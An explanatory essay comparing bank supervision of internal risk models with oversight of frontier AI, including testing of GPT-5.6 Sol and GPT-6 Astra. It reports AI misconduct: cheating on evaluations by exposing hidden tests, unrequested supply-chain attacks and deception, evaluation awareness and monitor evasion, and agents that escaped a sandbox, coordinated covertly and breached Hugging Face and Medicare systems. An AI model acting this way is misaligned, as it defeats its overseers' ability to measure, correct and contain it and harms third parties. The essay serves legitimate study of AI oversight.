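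The banks seem to have known about the risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported less risk, even when lending to the same company. But the data did not include interest rates, so the researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small share of the loans. This limitation weakens the evidence that the banks knew about the risk, but does not affect the estimates of default.

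Banks underestimated defaults mostly on new loans. They did not just lower their estimates for old loans when a portfolio switched, which a supervisor would probably have noticed. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it. The approved models were also slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, so a supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly by risk would have missed that the probabilities were too low.

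Part of this could have happened without anyone trying to cheat. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the bank with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so each bank collects the borrowers whose risk its model underestimates. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. But competition for loans doesn't easily explain why banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities for the same companies.

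Supervisors missed the problem when they approved these models because they had hundreds to check and looked at them one at a time, which left them with fewer loans to draw conclusions from. They also did not see the interest rates. The researchers could pool five years of loans from all 45 banks, a record that a supervisor approving a model in 2008 did not have.

### The European Central Bank sends in inspectors

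The European Central Bank (ECB), which now supervises the largest banks in the euro area, later checked their models on a much larger scale. Its Targeted Review of Internal Models ran from 2016 to April 2021. According to the ECB (2021), supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. The investigations covered models for credit risk, market risk (losses from changing prices) and counterparty risk (losses when the other side of a trade fails to pay). Behn and colleagues put the staff involved at around 100.

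The inspectors made more than 5,000 findings, an average of about 25 per investigation. The ECB estimated that around a third of them had a material effect on matters such as the bank's capital requirement. It then ordered the banks to correct the problems by set deadlines. The ECB announced that the review raised risk-weighted assets for the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, that is about €22 billion more capital. GlobalCapital, in *ECB: TRIM will shave 70bp from bank capital ratios*, reported that the banks' main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points.

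The 12% correction is hard to compare with the 76% gap in Germany. The German researchers looked at company loans and knew which borrowers had defaulted. The ECB did its review years later, covered several kinds of risk in many countries, and changed the numbers where its inspectors could show that a model broke the rules.

Andrea Enria, who chaired the ECB's supervisory board, said in the ECB's announcement that the review had confirmed that banks could use their own models consistently across the euro area. The ECB did not conclude that they should stop using them. Enria was defending a system he ran, and he called the review the ECB's biggest project ever. The models can probably work, but keeping them reliable takes a lot of people, and the ECB took about five years to review them.

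### The London Whale: examiners inside the bank

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest banks year-round. In 2012 its team at JPMorgan Chase, then the country's largest bank, missed one of the best-known trading losses of the decade.

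Traders at JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office in London built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations investigated for nine months and published its findings in a staff report of about 300 pages, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

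JPMorgan limited its traders' risk partly through value at risk, a model's estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days. As one trading office's risk approached and passed its limits, the bank replaced the model. The new one roughly halved the office's value at risk in January 2012, while the office's positions kept growing. According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, the Senate inquiry found that JPMorgan had changed how it measured risk to get around its own limits, and that approval went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The bank withdrew the model in May 2012, after the scandal broke. Four months later it revised its model again, which lowered value at risk for the whole bank by 20%, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report.

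Scott Waterhouse, who led the OCC's team at JPMorgan, told the investigators that Dimon had stopped some data reports because he thought they gave the OCC too much information, Treasury & Risk (2013) reported. The bank also blamed a data breach. When the chief financial officer agreed to resume the reports, Dimon reportedly raised his voice angrily. Waterhouse also recalled bank executives yelling at examiners and calling them "stupid". The episode shows that examiners with permanent access to a bank can still depend on what its managers choose to send, though it doesn't show that the missing reports would have revealed the London trades.

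The bank's managers also pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months, according to Mother Jones. An examiner reading the reported figures would have thought the losses were smaller than they were.

Yet some of the most useful warnings did reach the OCC. JPMorgan sent it reports showing that the bank had broken its own risk limits hundreds of times, Mother Jones reported. According to an internal email from April 2012, the office had been over one limit for 71 days, by 1,074%. OCC officials said at the Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. Carl Levin, the senator who chaired the inquiry, asked one of them whether the new risk measure should have been a red flag, and the official said yes.

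The Senate report blamed both the bank and the OCC. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), it criticised the agency for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses* said the report accused both of failing to notice warning signs or deliberately downplaying them. After reviewing the trades, the OCC called them "unsafe and unsound" and concluded that they had increased the bank's risk rather than reduced it.

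The examiners worked on site and had the reports, but did not follow them up. To notice the problem, someone had to compare the breached limits with the new model and ask why the measured risk had fallen while the trades got bigger. That takes enough expertise to be suspicious of a model and enough time to read about a part of the bank that nobody had marked as dangerous. Losses that examiners prevent don't get long reports written about them, so one prominent failure can't tell us whether resident examiners are worth having overall.

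### Comparisons, floors and guidance

One remedy is to ask different banks about the same borrowers. An earlier draft of the German study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), cites a 2013 Basel Committee report that found banks' estimates varied widely even for identical loans. If one bank reports 0.1% and another 1% for the same company, at least one of them is wrong, and the supervisor knows which estimates to investigate. The German data weakly suggest that such comparisons help. Banks seemed to understate risk less for companies that also had a rating from an outside agency, which gave supervisors a number to compare with, though only 0.1% of the companies had one.

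Comparing banks' estimates with one another cannot reveal a mistake that every bank makes. To find one, supervisors need to know what happened to the loans. The Basel Committee has disclosure templates for both kinds of check. One gives default probabilities by portfolio in a common format, and another compares past estimates with actual defaults (backtesting).

Another remedy limits how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms included an output floor, which, once fully phased in, prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If all of a bank's loans were like the €100 million loan above, the standard approach would require €8 million per loan, so the floor would be €5.8 million. Without the floor, reporting a default probability of 0.1% would lower the requirement to €2.37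 million.

A floor's great attraction is that it works even if the supervisor doesn't understand the model. But a bank that lends to very safe companies can't reduce its capital requirement below the floor, so it may as well look for riskier customers who pay more. The reform has also been slow. A 2018 summary by the consultancy Management Solutions showed the floor reaching 72.5% in 2027. Behn and colleagues wrote in 2021 that major jurisdictions had yet to implement the reforms and that bank lobbyists were pushing back. The EU began phasing in its version only in 2025.

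Regulators have also written guidance on how banks should manage their models. In the United States, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published theirs in April 2011. JPMorgan adopted the model that it later withdrew nine months after that, so the guidance was evidently not enough to prevent it.

In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance, which covers how banks develop and validate models, who is responsible for them, and how to manage models bought from outside suppliers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. A 2025 bulletin had already stated that community banks did not have to validate their models every year.

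The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use both. Leaving them out avoids writing rules that might soon be obsolete, but it means the revised advice covers banks' ordinary statistical models and not the AI systems that supervisors understand least.

### Why keep the banks' own models at all?

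Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt to any measure used to set their capital requirements. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Defenders of internal models argue that simple rules also change what banks do. If every company loan needs the same capital, a careful bank must hold as much capital as a reckless one. Models that distinguish safer borrowers from riskier ones can correct this, and the German banks' approved models did rank borrowers better. Banks using the new approach also expanded lending most to companies that looked safe, as the reform intended, but the models understated default probabilities most for those companies.

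The German study does not settle whether the reform was bad overall, because it does not weigh the benefits of extra lending against the costs of thinner capital. Based on its evidence, it seems sensible to let banks use models to distinguish between borrowers, while a floor and outside checks stop them from choosing their own level of safety. The Basel reforms go roughly in this direction.

### What AI overseers would need for the same checks

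Bank supervisors had more legal access than most AI overseers have. A bank needed its supervisor's approval before it could use its own model to set its capital, and the ECB could send in inspectors and order corrections. A company can still resist an examiner, as JPMorgan did, but an AI developer can usually just dismiss an outside tester it has invited in.

They also had data in the same form from every bank. "Probability of default within a year" means much the same thing at two banks, and the German credit register listed both banks' estimates side by side. AI developers often run different tests under different conditions, so a refusal rate of 99% at one company may be no better than 95% at another. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison by giving every developer the same unpublished set of dangerous requests.

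The record of losses is the hardest part of bank supervision to copy for AI. The German researchers could compare predictions with outcomes across about 238,000 yearly loan records. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and compiling one would require an unacceptable number of them. Banking has a milder version of this problem with loans that hardly ever default. Jens Weidmann, then head of the Bundesbank, said in 2014 that the default probability of such loans was hard to assess. A wrong estimate may matter most for these loans.

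Smaller failures are easier to count. Before releasing a model, a developer could predict how often users would get past its safeguards, or how often its agents would act outside their instructions, and report the actual numbers six months later. Comparing the two would show which developers were regularly too optimistic, provided that they looked for the failures and reported them honestly, though it would not prove that a disaster was unlikely.

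The interest rates in the German study were evidence of what the banks believed when they had money at stake, but the supervisors never saw them. An AI developer also makes decisions that reveal its beliefs, such as which models to keep away from most of its staff. As another check, a regulator could ask for a record of these decisions along with the safety report, and then ask about any model that the company describes as safe but handles as if it were dangerous.

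## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: what outside testing can establish

AI regulators have no record of catastrophes to check predictions against, so much of what they know about a new model comes from tests. In 2026 OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September.

OpenAI itself decided whether to release GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. To judge that decision, a regulator would have needed to know what the models could do, what they might do without being asked, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The outside testers included METR, a nonprofit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that cannot block a release. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra.

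### METR's time horizon for Sol

METR tests a model on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not a measure of how long the model can keep running.

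To get one number from all these tasks, METR fits a curve of this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1, for example, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. For a strong model, results on the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so a horizon of several days is an extrapolation.

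Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would grade it on. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

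METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also tried two other ways of scoring the runs, and got very different answers.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

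Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as failures can understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. They may well be right, but a regulator shouldn't treat them as the result of METR's own test.

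A regulator could conclude from the test that Sol cheats fairly often and can complete, without cheating, many coding tasks that take a person several hours. The test couldn't establish an upper limit on Sol's abilities or rank it against its rivals. At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead.

METR had better access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. In return, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

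AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%. These are minimum figures, because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

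AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. This is slow, and AISI worries that faster releases will leave less time for it. A regulator who receives a test score should ask whether anyone read the transcripts.

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

A hacking test with one clear goal gave a firmer result. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. In December, AISI announced that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had defeated it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The original Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol always failed.

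Twelve successes in a row are enough to establish a capability, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of achieving them. But that rate applies only to Zero Energy, which was easier to attack than a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

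AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than they did in the test, since better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. Sol might therefore have succeeded with another tester, so its failures are weaker evidence than Astra's successes.

### The September test of Astra

In September, AISI published a test of whether Astra would attack something that nobody had asked it to attack. This is a test of propensity, unlike tests of whether a model can break into a network on request, which measure capability.

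AISI modelled the test on recent incidents in which AI agents had attacked real open-source projects. It gave a pre-release version of Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool and website, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to detect and block hacking.

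A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on a simulated target outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, deceiving simulated developers in the process. Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

Astra's behavior depended heavily on its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 25 days before AISI's own account, gives earlier results from the institute. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A regulator would need to know what changed between the 12% and the 29.2% before quoting either as Astra's attack rate. The 2 in 500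 is also imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clear "no" might have produced fewer attacks. But real users also give vague answers, and some run agents with nobody there to reply.

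OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one, the company gave each model very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue from the same point. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's.

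Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits in OpenAI's tests, but more than four times worse in AISI's. Both results can be true because how likely a model is to exceed its limits depends on the situation. A regulator who had seen only OpenAI's tests would probably have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's test too, which is a good argument for having tests designed by someone other than the developer.

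None of these rates measures the product customers use. The public version of Astra comes with classifiers, and OpenAI monitors its use of tools. The 29.2% in AISI's test would fall to about 0.3% if these safeguards stopped 99% of the attacks, and to 14.6% if they stopped half. AISI tested Astra without its classifiers, so its result can't show which figure is closer. Most customers also don't give Astra an extremely hard hacking challenge with an apparently accidental internet connection.

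Testing without safeguards is still useful because safeguards sometimes fail. OpenAI does it too, to see how the underlying model behaves. AISI's result is good evidence that nobody should run Astra unmonitored on hacking tasks with an open internet connection. To learn how safe the released product is, testers would have to repeat the experiment with the safeguards on and then try to get past them.

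### When the model recognises the test

AISI said the main limitation of its September result was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This is a form of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation.

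Evaluation awareness could bias a result in either direction. A model might attack targets because it thinks they are fake and no one will get hurt, so the test would exaggerate the danger. It might also behave well because it thinks it is being watched, so the test would make it look safer than it is. AISI can't yet say how much this affected Astra. It notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they exceeded their permitted limits. A model's stated belief that its environment is simulated is therefore little reassurance.

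Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by looking for it in the model's chain of thought. At a high reasoning-effort setting, Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour it saw are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

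More realistic tests help reduce evaluation awareness, in which a model suspects it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models doing real work. OpenAI also had another model try to identify the original run in pairs that each included one original and one Astra replay. It wrongly picked the replay 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. On tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which makes it less likely that Astra scored better only because it recognized the tests.

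This method misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Hiding the signs of a test is also hard. In April, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who its operator was.

METR had found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch Sol cheating and concealing its mistakes, it could probably catch something worse. METR added that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaved less in OpenAI's tests, which could mean that it is better aligned or better at avoiding detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. That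 finding rests largely on tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot show whether models are only getting better at evading monitors, because checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Even if no model could recognise a test, rare misbehaviour would be hard to rule out. In the earlier example of a safety claim, 1,000 failed attacks were decent evidence only against success rates above about 0.3%. The same calculation works for any number of independent runs, n. To find p, the highest rate of misbehaviour that n clean runs leave plausible, set the chance of a clean record equal to 5%:

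(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 330 |
| 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

It takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. A single failure in those runs would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a popular agent that does a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day.

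Apollo's results show how easily a small test can miss rare misbehavior. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983^100). Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, its falsification rate with those prompts is probably below 1 in 6,700, but that bound doesn't apply to other tasks.

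Long tasks are expensive to repeat, unlike short ones such as this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take more than 50 years if done one after another.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If their monitor catches only half of them, they need 60,000 clean runs to support the same claim. And it assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. The 20,000 runs of one scenario may be close to independent, but they don't cover the other situations that arise in real use.

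The last of these assumptions fails if a model can tell tests from real use. Suppose it recognises half of 30,000 test runs and behaves well in those because they are tests. That leaves at most 15,000 useful runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Even this bound may be too low, because the tests a model fails to recognise may also be the ones least likely to prompt misbehaviour. In the worst case, the model misbehaves only when it is confident that it is not being tested. More runs would then give a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests but no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

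### Can certification close the gap?

Some researchers think regulators mainly lack a way to measure safety. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that no major AI law states what failure rate is acceptable or how to check it, and they propose a certificate that would do both. A public authority would set the maximum failure probability and the range of conditions under which the system must meet it. Testers would then estimate the system's actual failure rate without seeing how it works inside.

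The testers would take an input, such as a camera image, and make many small random changes to it. For each version, they would record how confident the system was in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the testers can estimate how often that confidence would cross a chosen threshold, even if this is too rare to appear in the sample. They would repeat this for many inputs and average the results. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true figure and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

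One strength of the proposal is that elected or appointed officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers would only measure it. At present the developer often does both. Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system. The method works well there because engineers can list the conditions in which a car has to brake, and the road doesn't change in response to the test.

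The method suits general-purpose agents much less well, because nobody can list everything that people will ask them to do, and an agent that works for 15 hours doesn't give a single answer with a confidence score. The method covers random errors but not deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the risk from hacking tools. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption doesn't always hold, for example when language models read misspelled text. Boeing's analysis of MCAS also had a numerical safety target, which a doubtful assumption made easier to meet.

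Rost takes the opposing view that no one, including the developer, can yet know some of what regulators want to know. He says that finding a highly capable AI system whose unknowns could all be resolved by disclosure would prove him wrong. Sol and Astra aren't such systems. OpenAI had full access to Astra, yet six days after the release it published a clarification that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

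AISI believes that its September method, which starts from past incidents, could work on a much larger scale. It has also built software that does more runs where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. Longer tasks that are harder to cheat on would improve METR's estimates. But a test built from past incidents covers failures that someone has already seen, and AISI calls the detection of new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

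Certification therefore seems useful for narrow systems, and for failures in general-purpose models that testers can provoke and count. For an agent that recognises tests, a certified failure rate would imply more precision than the tests can support. A regulator would do better to require that the agent be isolated and monitored, in case the tests missed something.

On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The guidance addresses gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models, according to Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. AISI says it covers the technical practices that developers most urgently need and how AISI will work with industry and others to develop them. It makes sense to address developers directly, because an outside tester who receives a finished model shortly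 before release can't fix problems that arose during training. The plan to develop these practices suggests that some of them don't exist yet, even inside the companies.

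## The 2026 agent incidents: how authorities found out

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing a model it never planned to release, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well models could attack software. OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

OpenAI had to decide whether to keep running the tests, and public authorities had to decide whether to step in. Both needed to know what the agents were doing, and the authorities depended on OpenAI or a victim to tell them. OpenAI had the records, but some of its staff saw warning signs weeks before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood them.

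### The warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble to training runs in the spring. Agents in separate runs shared a service for installing software packages. On 12 May, one agent used the service to leave a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the same service. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the message board during a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

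The agents' heavy use crashed the package service, and on 5 July OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it the day before. The company took the service offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. Others in the company knew about the board, much as FAA test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS when the agency's certification engineers did not.

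### Two companies with half the evidence each

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, using flaws in its software and login credentials left exposed online. They downloaded private code and a limited amount of internal data.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not tell from them which model was involved.

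On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time about agents attacking its own systems. Nobody linked it to Hugging Face at first. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

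Ten days passed between the break-in and the public explanation, and for nine of them OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could see the damage and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but identifying the attacker required evidence from both. An authority that received a report from only one company would also have struggled to identify the attacker.

### What METR and Redwood could see

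OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and let them talk to nine of its researchers.

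METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts also showed why the agents did it. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the codes. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

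As far as METR knows, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have cheated just by handing in the codes. An overseer could learn from Hugging Face's logs what the agents took, but not that a badly designed test had given them a reason to take it. That reason matters for prevention, because removing the impossible tasks would have removed one of the main motives.

METR's access had limits, and some of them fell on the questions an overseer would most want to ask.

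- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.
- The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away from its own staff too. Nor could they search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data.
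- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out. One noted removal concerned how the main model was trained and used.

The first batch of data was also too narrow. OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Any overseer who receives records selected by a company could do the same check.

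Three people couldn't read all the material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, and found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

METR says it knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, has legal authority to investigate air accidents and doesn't need the manufacturer to invite it back. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

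### The Medicare case

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. OpenAI's agents accessed systems connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but OpenAI did not discover this until August. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

California has since alleged in a lawsuit that the agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The allegation doesn't establish whose data the agents saw or how much.

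The delays can be compared with those in the Hugging Face case. The Medicare figures are ranges that allow for any day in June and any day in August.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 32 to 91 days |
| From OpenAI's discovery to its notice | Same day | 10 to 40 days |
| From access to OpenAI's notice | 9 days | 72 to 101 days |

A law requiring OpenAI to notify the victim within 24 hours of discovering an incident would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI told it the same day. It would have brought the Australian notice forward by at least nine days, and possibly by more than five weeks. But it would not have shortened the month or more before OpenAI discovered the access.

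The parliamentary hearing took place at least three weeks after the notice and three to five months after the agents had been in the systems. By then a committee could ask what had gone wrong but could no longer affect the response.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models and of creating a public nuisance. It wants the court to order safer testing and impose financial penalties. No court has ruled on the allegations. By the time of the filing, the European Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

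The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents, but that count covers several major developers and includes cases in which agents faked results, so the two counts don't measure the same thing.

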